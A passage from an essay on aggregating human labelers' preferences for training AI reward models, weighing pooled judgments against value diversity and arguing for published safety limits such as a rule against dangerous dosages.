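Pooling is also more stable because it averages out individual lapses, and it gives the developer one system to test instead of several. Dawes provides some support for ignoring individual weights when people are trying to predict the same thing. In all five studies he summarizes, giving every cue equal weight predicted the outcomes better than the judges' own fitted policies did on average. When University of Illinois students predicted other students' grades, for example, equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades, compared with an average of 0.50 for the fitted policies. This is a good argument for pooling judgments of fact, but it doesn't carry over to differences in values, where there is no outcome to predict and a stable system may overrule the same people every time.

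The most serious worry is that some minority preferences are dangerous. A few labelers may prefer answers that help people commit violence, and a developer shouldn't train a model to satisfy that preference for the sake of pluralism. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) calls for training that preserves "legitimate diversity" while enforcing minimal safety constraints. The developer would set limits that apply to everyone and let the weights vary only within those limits. Deciding what counts as legitimate is a value judgment, so the developer should publish the limits and the reasons for them.

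Such limits are still needed when labels are pooled, because pooling suppresses dangerous preferences only when they are rare. Suppose four labelers prefer a clear, confident answer with a dangerous dosage, and a fifth, a pharmacist, rejects it. A reward model trained on the pooled labels will learn mostly from the four. A rule against dangerous dosages would protect users no matter how many labelers liked the answer.
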